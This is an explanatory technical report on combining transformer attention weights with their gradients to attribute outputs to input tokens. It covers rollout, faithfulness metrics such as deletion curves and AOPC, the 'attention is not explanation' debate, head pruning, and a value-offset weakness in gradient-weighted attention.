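# Combining attention weights and gradients to explain transformer outputs

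## Attention, gradients and attribution scores

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations, using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Today's language models are transformers, and so are many image classifiers. A transformer computes a set of output scores, such as one for each word that might come next in a text or one for each class that a picture might belong to. Explanation methods try to trace one of those scores back to the parts of the input that raised or lowered it.

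Many of these methods use both attention weights and gradients. Attention weights determine how much information passes from one part of the input to another. Gradients measure how strongly a chosen output depends on any number inside the network.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer works on tokens. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) defines a token as a discrete unit of input that the network treats as a whole, such as a word, a piece of a word or a single character in text, or a small patch in an image. ViT (the Vision Transformer, a standard image classifier) cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 picture becomes 196 tokens. The network represents each token by a vector, a list of typically several hundred numbers or more. It then passes all the vectors through a stack of layers that gradually change them.

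Each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately, without looking at the others. So if the word "not" is to change what the network makes of the word "good" three places later, the information has to travel through attention at some layer. (This is most of the reason why people look to attention for explanations in the first place.)

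Attention starts by computing three new vectors for every token, using three trained matrices. They go by the names query, key and value. To find out how much token i should take from token j, the network multiplies the query of i with the key of j, entry by entry, and adds up the results. A large sum means that token i takes a lot from token j, and what it takes is token j's value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation fits in two lines, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, write as follows:

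A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, so the entries are positive and each row sums to one. If a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output O for that token is 0.67 times the first value vector, plus 0.24 times the second, plus 0.09 times the third.

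The entry A_ij is the *attention weight* from token i to token j, or how much i "attends to" j. The matrix A is an *attention map*. In language models that generate text from left to right, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the weights for later tokens are zero.

A layer runs this operation several times in parallel, each time with separate trained matrices. Each parallel copy is called a *head* and has its own attention map. The layer joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with one more matrix. ViT-base and the text model BERT-base, which are used in many experiments in this field, both have 12 layers of 12 heads, so each model produces 144 attention maps for a single input.

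The output of attention doesn't replace the token's old vector. The network *adds* it:

new vector = old vector + attention output

The *residual connection* carries the old vector forward, and the feed-forward part has one as well. Because of it, a token keeps its own information even at a layer where its attention weight on itself is close to zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole model as a running sum to which each head and each feed-forward block adds a term. Leaving aside the rescaling steps between blocks, a language model's final scores then split into one piece per head, one per feed-forward block and one from the original token.

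To classify an input, BERT and ViT add a *classification token*, written [CLS], to the front of the sequence. It represents no word or image patch. The last step of the classifier uses only this token's final vector, so information from an image patch can affect the prediction only if attention carries it to the classification token, directly or through other tokens. Language models that generate text don't need a classification token because they predict the next token from the final vector of the last token in the sequence.

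### The target output and its gradient

The last step produces one raw score, called a *logit*, for each class or possible next token. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each explanation covers one number, called the *target output*, which is usually the logit or probability of a single class or next token.

The target output need not be the one the model ranked highest. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, one can ask which patches support "zebra" and then which support "elephant". An explanation that changes with the target output is a *targeted explanation* (*class-specific*, where the outputs are classes). Attention maps alone can't provide this, because the network uses the same 144 matrices to compute every class score.

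Gradients depend on the target output. Suppose that raising one attention weight from 0.24 to 0.25, with everything computed before it held fixed, raises the score for "zebra" from 5.00 to 5.02. The score changes by twice as much as the weight, so the gradient of the score with respect to that weight is about 2. The exact gradient is the value this ratio approaches as the change in the weight shrinks to zero. A negative gradient means that raising the weight lowers the score. The same weight can have a gradient of 2 for "zebra" and −1 for "elephant".

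Backpropagation finds the gradients for all the internal numbers in a single backward pass, whereas nudging each number in turn would take one run of the network per number. It applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the target output back towards the input. By the chain rule, if z changes twice as fast as x, and y changes three times as fast as z, then y changes six times as fast as x. Where several paths lead from x to y, their effects add up. Training uses the same procedure, with the model's error in place of the target output.

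For the attention weights, the result is the *attention gradient* ∇A, a matrix of the same shape as the attention map, with one derivative for each weight.

### From sensitivity to contribution

People generally want an explanation to give each token an *attribution score*, a number for how much that token contributed to the target output. The score is positive if the token pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. A gradient alone is not an attribution score. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) point out that partial derivatives show which changes would make a picture look more or less like a car to the classifier, rather than which parts of the picture are evidence for a car.

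The difference shows up even in a function of two variables. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, take a simple model of someone's capital in ten years' time, based on two investments:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. Suppose the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 came from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Each contribution is the gradient multiplied by the amount invested. This is called *gradient times input*, and here it ranks the two investments in the opposite order from the gradient alone.

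In a linear function like this one, the products add up exactly to the output, as *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) explains for linear classifiers. In a transformer, which is far from linear, the products are an approximation. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) derives them from f(x) − f(0) ≈ x · ∇f(x), which assumes the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way back to zero. The scores are therefore relative to an all-zero input, so an input close to zero gets a score close to zero, even if its gradient is steep. The scores also may not add up to the output. For example, if f = x₁x₂, with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, the output is 6, the gradients are 2 and 3, and both products are 6. Each score is correct by itself, because setting either variable to zero would reduce the output by 6, but together they add up to 12. Attention contains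 many multiplications like this one, including A times V.

When the input is a token, gradient times input gives one product for each entry of the token's vector. Ferrando and colleagues describe the usual next step, which is to add these products into a single score per token. Gradient times input is old by the standards of the field but still in use, sometimes under other names. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the internal mechanisms of language models rediscovered it as "attribution patching".

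### Possible routes and the ones that matter

The methods in this report apply much the same recipe to the attention weights. An attention weight describes how much information token i could take from token j at a given point in the network. Whether that information affects the score for "zebra" depends on all the later processing, much of which attention maps leave out. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, stress that the gradient covers all of this processing, including the feed-forward parts and the final classification step. The gradient can therefore pick out the attention weights that matter to the chosen output. If the three attention weights from before, 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, have attention gradients of 0.1, 2 and −1, the products are about 0.07, 0.48 and −0.09. The token with the largest attention weight now counts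 for little, the second counts for most, and the third counts against the target output. Multiplying an attention map by its attention gradient, entry by entry, gives *gradient-weighted attention*, A ⊙ ∇A. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, argue for combining the two because the weights describe how information moves forward through the network, while the gradients trace the output's dependence backward. Methods that use only the weights, such as rollout (which multiplies the attention maps of successive layers), do not pick out the weights that matter to a chosen output.

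### Measuring whether an explanation is faithful

Every method of this kind ranks the tokens, but the ranking may be wrong. Researchers want explanations to be faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines *faithfulness* as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

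This is different from looking sensible to a person. Samek and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 3. A heatmap (the attribution scores drawn over the image) that highlights the whole digit looks tidy, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose 3 over 8 or 9. The evidence for that choice is the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left, where there is only empty background.

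The most common way to measure faithfulness is the *deletion test*. Researchers rank the tokens or pixels by attribution score, remove the top 10 per cent, usually by masking them or overwriting them with a neutral or random value, and run the model again. They then remove the top 20 per cent, and so on. If the model relies most on the highest-ranked inputs, its output should deteriorate quickly. Researchers can also remove the lowest-ranked inputs first, in which case a good ranking should leave the output nearly intact through many removals.

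Chefer and colleagues ran both versions on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels and recorded how often the model's top answer was still correct. Plotting this accuracy against the share of masked pixels gives a falling curve, which the *area under the curve* summarises in one number. A lower area is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a higher area is better when the least relevant are removed first. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes the same test with the predicted probability on the vertical axis instead of accuracy.

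*AOPC*, the "area over the perturbation curve", comes from Samek and colleagues and measures the drop instead of what remains. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht give the form that is common for text:

AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of test examples, ŷ is the class the model predicted for the intact input xᵢ, and x̃ᵢ is the same input with k per cent of its tokens masked. If masking lowers the probability of ŷ from 0.90 to 0.60, the example contributes 0.30. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compute the value for k = 10, 20, …, 90 and report the average.

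Shanklin and colleagues show that AOPC, the average drop in the model's score, equals the original score minus the normalised area under the deletion curve, provided both metrics use the same model score and the same weighted steps. For example, an input whose score starts at 0.90 and averages 0.35 over the deletion steps has an AOPC of 0.55. Published figures often don't fit this relation because papers compute the metrics differently. *Grad-SAM* (2022), for example, computes AOPC from the change in accuracy rather than from the predicted probability.

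The *log-odds* score compares the same two probabilities as a ratio:

log-odds(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ) / p(ŷ | xᵢ) ]

The name "log-odds" is a little loose, since the formula contains probabilities and no odds. The result is negative when masking lowers the probability. With natural logarithms, the fall from 0.90 to 0.60 gives −0.41. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would add only 0.05 to AOPC, but it gives a more negative result here, −0.69, because the logarithm depends on the proportional change.

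The better direction flips with the order of removal, which makes tables of results easy to misread:

| Measurement | What it averages | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve | Accuracy or probability that remains | Lower is better | Higher is better |
| AOPC | Drop in predicted probability | Higher is better | Lower is better |
| Log-odds | Logarithm of the probability after masking divided by the probability before | Lower (more negative) is better | Higher (closer to zero) is better |

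## Why attention weights alone are not enough

Attention and the habit of reading its weights as an explanation both predate the transformer. Earlier text classifiers often used a recurrent encoder, a network that processes a text word by word and gives each word a vector that also depends on the words around it. An attention layer then weighted these vectors, added them up, and passed the sum to a final classification step. Researchers coloured the words by weight and treated those with the highest weights as the reason for the decision.

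### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

"Attention is not Explanation" uses Kendall's τ to measure how closely attention weights agree with other measures of word importance. τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With a recurrent encoder, the average τ between attention weights and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and only about 0.1 on posts about baseball and hockey. On the film reviews, attention agreed slightly less with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the output changes when one word is removed (about 0.30). Agreement was much higher with a simple encoder that processes each word separately,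 about 0.65 on the film reviews, so the recurrent encoder seems to be part of the problem. When the attention layer assigns a weight to the vector for a word such as "waste", that vector may already contain information from anywhere in the review.

For the second check, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model fixed and replaced its attention weights. In one review, the model put a lot of weight on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning very negative. They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights at random typically moved the score by only 0.006. They could find such alternatives for many texts in every dataset, though there were exceptions. When a model detected diabetes in a hospital discharge summary, for example, changing the weights usually did change the output, probably because a few words determine it.

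Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They found the first experiment convincing but objected to the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters that it learned together with all the others. Jain and Wallace had bypassed those parameters and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any actual model would produce them. A classifier that reduces 179 words (the average length of an IMDB review in these experiments) to one number can also get the same number from many different weightings, so the existence of a second weighting doesn't make the first one a false explanation.

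Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to reproduce the original model's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the weights couldn't be changed as much as in the earlier experiment. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the film reviews, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with the weights from the model trained to reproduce the predictions. The original weights evidently contained real information about which words matter.

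In the full model, attention sometimes made little difference. Forcing all the attention weights to be equal lowered the F1 score from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics. If a model does almost as well without learned attention weights, they can't explain much of what it does.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, and say that their own results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the single faithful explanation. More recently, Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal arguments against attention are incorrect, and that the weights do have a causal role in tasks that depend on context. To show this, however, they first have to extract what they call "efficient attention" from the attention matrices,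 rather than use the raw weights directly.

### Erasing weights until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently of Jain and Wallace, used an easier test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, not the original words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the final classification step, leaving the encoder's output unchanged.

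"Is Attention Interpretable?" (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested 24 classifiers, none of them a transformer. The classifiers sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, or predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Half of them had a single attention layer over all the words. The other half had one layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and the tests used only the attention over sentences. Eight models had recurrent encoders, eight had convolutional encoders (which mix each word only with its near neighbours), and eight had no encoder.

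Serrano and Smith first removed one attention weight at a time. Removing the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports using attention as an explanation. But in most cases, neither removal changed the model's decision. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, both removals left the decision unchanged in 84 to 90 per cent of test cases, depending on the dataset.

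So they went on removing weights, in order, until the decision flipped. The idea is the same as in the deletion test: a good ranking should flip the decision early. They compared four rankings:

- a random order
- the attention weights, largest first
- the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, largest first
- each attention weight multiplied by its gradient, largest first.

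Ranking by attention usually flipped the model's decision with fewer removals than a random order, but ranking by gradient often needed far fewer. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking in more than half of the test cases. In all 16, the cases where the gradient ranking needed fewer outnumbered the cases where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of attention and gradient often, but not always, needed slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone.

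Although the gradient alone does nearly as well as the product of gradient and attention weight, an experiment in Serrano and Smith's appendix gives a good reason to include the weight. They removed only the top item of each ranking. The product's top item flipped the decision more often than attention's in all 24 models, but the gradient's top item flipped it less often than attention's in 14 of them. This makes sense because a gradient is a rate of change per unit of weight, so an item with an attention weight of 0.001 may have a very steep gradient even though there is hardly any weight to remove.

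Attention did better in the models without encoders, where it matched or outperformed the gradient, but the product of the two was still often the most efficient ranking.

Serrano and Smith used the product of attention and gradient as a rival ranking to expose the weaknesses of attention, not as a new way to explain models. They say that none of their rankings is a gold standard, since finding the smallest possible decision-flipping set would mean trying every subset, which is far too slow. Their fourth ranking, the product, is an early form of gradient-weighted attention, with the probability of the predicted class as the target output. Its success may not carry over to transformers, because the classifiers they tested had one final attention layer with one set of weights, while BERT-base has 144 attention maps. In some models, even the better rankings flipped the decision only after a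 surprisingly large share of the words was removed, so a better ranking doesn't necessarily give a short explanation.

### Following attention through the layers

With a stack of attention layers there is a further problem. In the upper layers of a transformer, the vector at the position of "good" contains information from many other tokens, so a large attention weight on that position needn't mean that the word "good" itself was important. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced *rollout* to trace the weights back to the input. (The same paper introduced attention flow, which treats the weights as capacities in a network of pipes.)

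Rollout first averages the attention maps of all the heads in a layer, which gives one matrix A per layer. It then has to account for the residual connection. If V holds the token vectors that enter a layer, and one ignores the value matrices and the feed-forward part, the layer's output is

V + AV = (A + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The ones stand for each token keeping its own vector. The rows of A + I sum to two, so rollout halves everything:

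Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Finally, it multiplies the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left:

rollout = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾

The product of the layers' attention matrices sums over every path from an input token to a final position, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. For a classifier, the explanation is the classification token's row in the resulting matrix.

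Suppose there are two layers and three tokens: [CLS], "not" and "good". In the first layer, [CLS] gives the three tokens weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and "good" gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.4. In the second layer, [CLS] gives them 0.2, 0 and 0.8. (A real softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can come very close.) After the adjustment for the residual connection, the first-layer rows become 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 for [CLS] and 0, 0.3, 0.7 for "good", and the second-layer row for [CLS] becomes 0.6, 0, 0.4. The rollout score of "not" is then

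0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24

The classification token, [CLS], does not attend to "not" in the second layer, but "not" still gets almost a quarter of the total score. Half of its score comes from [CLS] attending to it directly in the first layer, and the other half comes through "good". The scores of "good" and [CLS] are 0.40 and 0.36.

Abnar and Zuidema tested raw attention weights and attention rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded the effect on the prediction, and compared the effects with the attention scores, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. The raw weights of the last layer had an average correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much less on a small version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment, where the correlation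 with input gradients was 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" acknowledges that rollout simplifies the model, and suggests adjusting the attention weights with gradients as a next step. For instance, rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally for every token in every layer, regardless of how large the two vectors are. Three other faults matter more for later methods.

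### One map for every class

For a photograph of a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map whether we want to explain the classifier's high score for "dog" or its high score for "cat".

Rollout can't give an explanation specific to one output, because its formula doesn't include the target output. As Cui and colleagues point out, it leaves out the final classification step. Swapping the parameters for "dog" and "cat" in that step would exchange the two scores but leave the rollout map unchanged.

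A third question is why the classifier prefers "dog" to "cat". To answer it, we can use the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit as the target output, so that evidence for both animals cancels out. Ferrando and colleagues describe this kind of explanation for language models, where many possible next tokens compete and several may have similar meanings.

An explanation method can use the target class in its calculation and still produce maps that aren't class-specific. Relevance propagation, for example, starts from the score of a chosen class and passes it backward through the network. Chefer and colleagues compared versions of it with their own method on pictures containing two objects, and those versions gave nearly the same map for both objects. Removing noise from a map doesn't necessarily make it class-specific either. *There is More to Attention* (2025) filters out much of the background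 noise in rollout-style maps, but the filtered maps are still the same for every class. To make them class-specific, the paper multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

An untargeted map can still do well when it only has to explain the model's top answer. Chefer and colleagues ran a deletion test that removes the most relevant pixels first, so a lower area under the curve is better. Rollout, which is untargeted, scored 20.05 per cent, compared with 17.03 for their own gradient-based method and 34.06 for Grad-CAM, an older gradient method that *is* targeted. If a photograph has one main object, a map of whatever the classifier used will mostly be a map of that object. The test can't show whether the map can separate two objects in the same image, such as the dog and the cat.

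### Support, opposition and value vectors

Rollout also doesn't show whether a token supports or opposes the prediction. Attention weights are never negative, and neither are their sums and products, so every token appears to support the prediction to some degree. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) shows how this can mislead, using a sentence that contains the words "questionable" and "popular". A sentiment classifier's attention weights ranked "popular" first, disagreeing with every other method tested. Gradient times input gave "questionable" a negative score, which is impossible with attention weights.

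Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often explanations get the direction of a feature's effect wrong. They removed the feature with the largest absolute score and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score's sign implied. Removing a feature with a large positive score, for example, should make the model less confident. Some models that answer questions about pictures instead became more confident after losing the regions they attended to most. Across six tasks and nine datasets, methods whose scores are always positive, such as raw attention, did worst. Multiplying attention by its gradient greatly reduced the errors but seldom eliminated them.

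Rollout also ignores the value vectors. An attention weight scales a token's value vector, so the token's contribution depends on both the weight and the vector's length. A token with a weight of 0.67 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.067, while a token with a weight of 0.24 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.48. Rollout would rank the first token higher, even though it contributes less.

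A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little to a head's output if the vector the weight multiplies is short. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT-base and measured both the weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply (after the head's output matrix). BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator token [SEP], which only marks where a passage ends. The vectors for [SEP] were short, and tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69), so the token contributed little despite its large weights. This would explain why changing those weights barely affected BERT's predictions, which had puzzled earlier researchers. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that the attention weights didn't show.

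The one-layer classifier that Lopardo and colleagues analysed is simple enough to show both faults in a formula. With a single head, its score is

f = Σₜ αₜ (w · vₜ)

where αₜ is the attention weight on token t, vₜ is the token's value vector, and w holds the parameters of the final step. If w · vₜ is zero, the token contributes nothing, however large its attention weight. If w · vₜ is negative, more attention to the token lowers the score. The attention weight alone reveals neither, but w · vₜ is also the gradient of the score with respect to αₜ.

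## What multiplying an attention weight by its gradient measures

Nearly the same formula, w · vₜ, holds for every head in a deep transformer, where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The formula shows what gradient-weighted attention measures and also shows a weakness.

### A message and its direction

A head's output for token i is the weighted sum

O_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

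Each term A_ij v_j is the message that token i receives from token j. Call the target output y, and let g_i be the gradient of y with respect to O_i. This is a vector pointing in the direction in which a small change to the head's output would raise y fastest. If A_ij grows by a tiny amount ε, then O_i changes by ε v_j, and y changes by about ε (g_i · v_j). The attention gradient is therefore

∇A_ij = g_i · v_j

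Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) derive this formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, with the training loss as y, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) also gives it. The vector g_i plays the same role as the final step's parameters in the one-layer classifier. But g_i differs between tokens and changes with the input and the target output, because it accounts for everything the network computes after the head.

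Multiplying both sides by the attention weight gives

A_ij ∇A_ij = g_i · (A_ij v_j)

The product of an attention weight and its gradient measures the message from token j to token i along the direction that raises the target output. A message at right angles to that direction scores zero, however long it is, and a message pointing the opposite way has a negative score. Unlike the raw attention weight, the score also depends on the length of the value vector.

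*Grad-SAM* justifies the product more loosely, as a way to find tokens that receive a lot of attention and would raise the score if they received more. Multiplying the two numbers is one natural way to require both conditions, and taking the smaller number is another. The formula above gives a better reason to multiply, because only the product equals the message's component along g_i, scaled by the length of g_i.

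Suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not great", followed by the separator token [SEP], and the target output is the logit for "negative". In one head, the classification token gives "not", "great" and [SEP] weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. (Leave out its weight on itself.) Let the value vectors have just two entries, (2, 0) for "not", (−1, 1) for "great" and (0.05, 0) for [SEP], and let g be (2, 1). The attention gradients are then 4, −1 and 0.1, and the products are

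0.1 × 4 = 0.4  0.3 × (−1) = −0.3  0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

In this example, the token with the largest attention weight matters least to the output because the vector it contributes is short, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for [SEP] in BERT. "Not" has the smallest attention weight but the highest score when that weight is multiplied by its gradient. "Great" counts against the output "negative", as it should.

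Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, saw this pattern in a real BERT model that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the head they show, the weights between [SEP] and other tokens were fairly large, but their attribution scores were small. Most of the credit for the answer "contradiction" went to the connections between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. (Their score averages the gradient over a range of scaled-down attention weights instead of using it at one point.)

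### An estimate of what deletion would do

The same product estimates how far y would fall if someone set A_ij to zero and left the other weights alone. The slope of y with respect to the weight is ∇A_ij, and the weight would change by −A_ij, so

y(with A_ij) − y(without A_ij) ≈ A_ij ∇A_ij

This is a *first-order* estimate, the first term of a Taylor expansion. Like gradient times input, it assumes the slope stays constant down to zero. It is fast to compute. BERT-base has about 2.4 million attention weights when it reads 128 tokens, and a single backward pass gives an estimate for all of them.

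The head's output is exactly linear in each attention weight, so any error in the estimate comes from what happens after the head. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied the equivalent problem for attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing an internal vector, in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They also found that most of the error came from later parts of the network. For neurons in the feed-forward layers, the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Examining a component alone is therefore not enough to judge whether its estimate is reliable.

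The size of the error varies. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) tested first-order estimates on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model solving school mathematics problems, by shrinking one token's vector at one layer and measuring the drop in the log-likelihood of the answer. Where the token's vector had a noticeable effect, the median drop was within about 10 per cent of the prediction. This is encouraging, but the test covered only eight solutions, and a good median does not rule out large individual errors. The test also shrank whole token vectors rather than attention weights.

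### From single weights to whole heads

Researchers who use gradient-weighted attention often credit the idea to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They were trying to make transformers smaller and wanted to know which heads they could remove. They multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, equal to 1 for a working head and 0 for a deleted one, and scored the head by how strongly the training loss L depends on that mask:

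I = average over inputs of |∂L/∂ξ| = average over inputs of |Att · ∂L/∂Att|

Here Att is the head's output. Michel and colleagues note that this is the same as an earlier Taylor method for removing parts of image networks.

The connection with single attention weights takes one line. If we add up the products for one token's row of the attention map, we get

Σ_j A_ij ∇A_ij = g_i · Σ_j A_ij v_j = g_i · O_i

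which is the head's output multiplied by its gradient. In the example, 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.06 = 0.16. Adding up the rows for all tokens gives the derivative with respect to the mask. So gradient-weighted attention splits Michel and colleagues' head score, before they take the absolute value, into one piece per pair of tokens. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, cite the 2019 paper for exactly this use, although the paper itself scores only whole heads.

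The individual products can show differences between heads that the total hides. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) points out that two heads with very different attention patterns can get similar head scores if their outputs are similar. A head with products of 0.16, 0 and 0 would have the same total as the one in the example, even though it contains no opposing evidence from "great".

The estimate worked well for choosing which heads to remove. Michel and colleagues removed a tenth of the heads at a time, starting with the lowest scores. They could remove about 20 per cent of the heads from an English-to-French translation model and 40 per cent from BERT without a noticeable loss in performance. The estimate also gave better results than ranking heads by the measured effect of removing each one separately. Most single removals did very little. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads in the translation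 model made a statistically significant difference when removed, and four of those eight removals improved the translations.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" found it essential to take the absolute value of a head's score on each input before averaging, because the scores of a head that helps on some inputs and hurts on others would otherwise cancel out. Losing the sign does no harm when choosing which heads to remove, but it does when explaining a single prediction, since "not" and "great" would then both seem to support the label "negative".

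### The value-offset problem

The product has a weakness that comes from the softmax. The argument below was derived for this report, though parts of it are well known.

Each row of an attention map sums to one. If we add the same vector c to every value vector, the head's output becomes

Σ_j A_ij (v_j + c) = O_i + c

The output shifts by c whatever the attention weights are. BERT and ViT both add a fixed vector, a *bias*, after mixing the heads' outputs, so we can cancel the shift by subtracting the corresponding amount from this bias. Every later number in the network then stays the same for every input. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) proves this invariance for softmax-weighted averages in general.

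The attention gradients do change, however. The network after the head works as before, so g_i is the same, but each gradient in the row goes from g_i · v_j to g_i · v_j + g_i · c. In the example, if c = (0.5, 0), then g · c = 1. The gradients 4, −1 and 0.1 become 5, 0 and 1.1, and the products become 0.5, 0 and 0.66. Now [SEP] has the largest product and "great" no longer counts against "negative", even though the model hasn't changed in any way that a user could detect.

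The offset adds A_ij (g_i · c) to each product. This term is a multiple of the attention weight, and its size has no limit. With g · c = 100, the products would be 10.4, 29.7 and 60.06, nearly proportional to the attention weights. With g · c = −100, all three would be negative, and a method that replaces negative scores with zero would set them all to zero.

Neither version's estimate is wrong, because each estimates the effect of a different intervention. Setting a weight to zero without raising the others leaves a row that sums to less than one, which a softmax never produces. In the rewritten model, this also removes some of the offset c that the bias is there to cancel. Head scores have the same problem, since a head's total in the example goes from 0.16 to 1.16.

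Other explanation methods have similar problems. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) added a constant to every input of an image classifier and adjusted the first layer's biases to cancel it, to compare the explanations for two networks that always give the same answer. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) multiplied a head's query parameters by a number and divided its key parameters by the same number. This leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the sizes of the parameter gradients, which some people use to choose which heads to remove. In the worst case, the choices for two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier differed in only 4 of 22 heads, but after the removals one version was 94.84 per cent accurate and the other 50.92 per cent, about the same as guessing.

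Kim's kind of rescaling doesn't change gradient-weighted attention. Rescaling the queries and keys in this way keeps the attention weights the same, and doubling the value vectors while halving the output matrix halves g_i, so g_i · v_j stays the same. Only the shift changes gradient-weighted attention, and the derivation shows that it *can* reorder the tokens, but not how much the offsets in ordinary trained models reorder them.

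### Comparing each token with the average

We can avoid the problem by taking the gradient one step earlier, with respect to the scores that go into the softmax. Call the score for tokens i and j s_ij. Raising it increases A_ij and lowers the other weights in the row in proportion to their size. By the chain rule,

∂y/∂s_ij = A_ij (∇A_ij − Σ_k A_ik ∇A_ik)

The sum is the attention-weighted average of the attention gradients in the row. An offset adds the same amount to each gradient and to their average, so it cancels in their difference. In the example, the average is 0.16, and the score gradients are 0.384 for "not", −0.348 for "great" and −0.036 for [SEP]. The offset raises the average to 1.16 but leaves the score gradients unchanged.

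The product compares a token's message with no message, and what "no message" means depends on where the constant terms are in the model. The score gradient instead compares the token's message with the average message in the row, which shows whether shifting a little attention to this token from the others would raise the target output. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) calls this comparison an "advantage", a reinforcement learning term for how much better an action is than the average action.

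The score gradients in a row therefore always sum to zero. If all three tokens carried the same helpful message, each token's score gradient would be zero, whereas multiplying each attention weight by its gradient would credit all three. Zero is reasonable if we want to know whether it mattered which token the head attended to, but misleading about where the helpful information came from.

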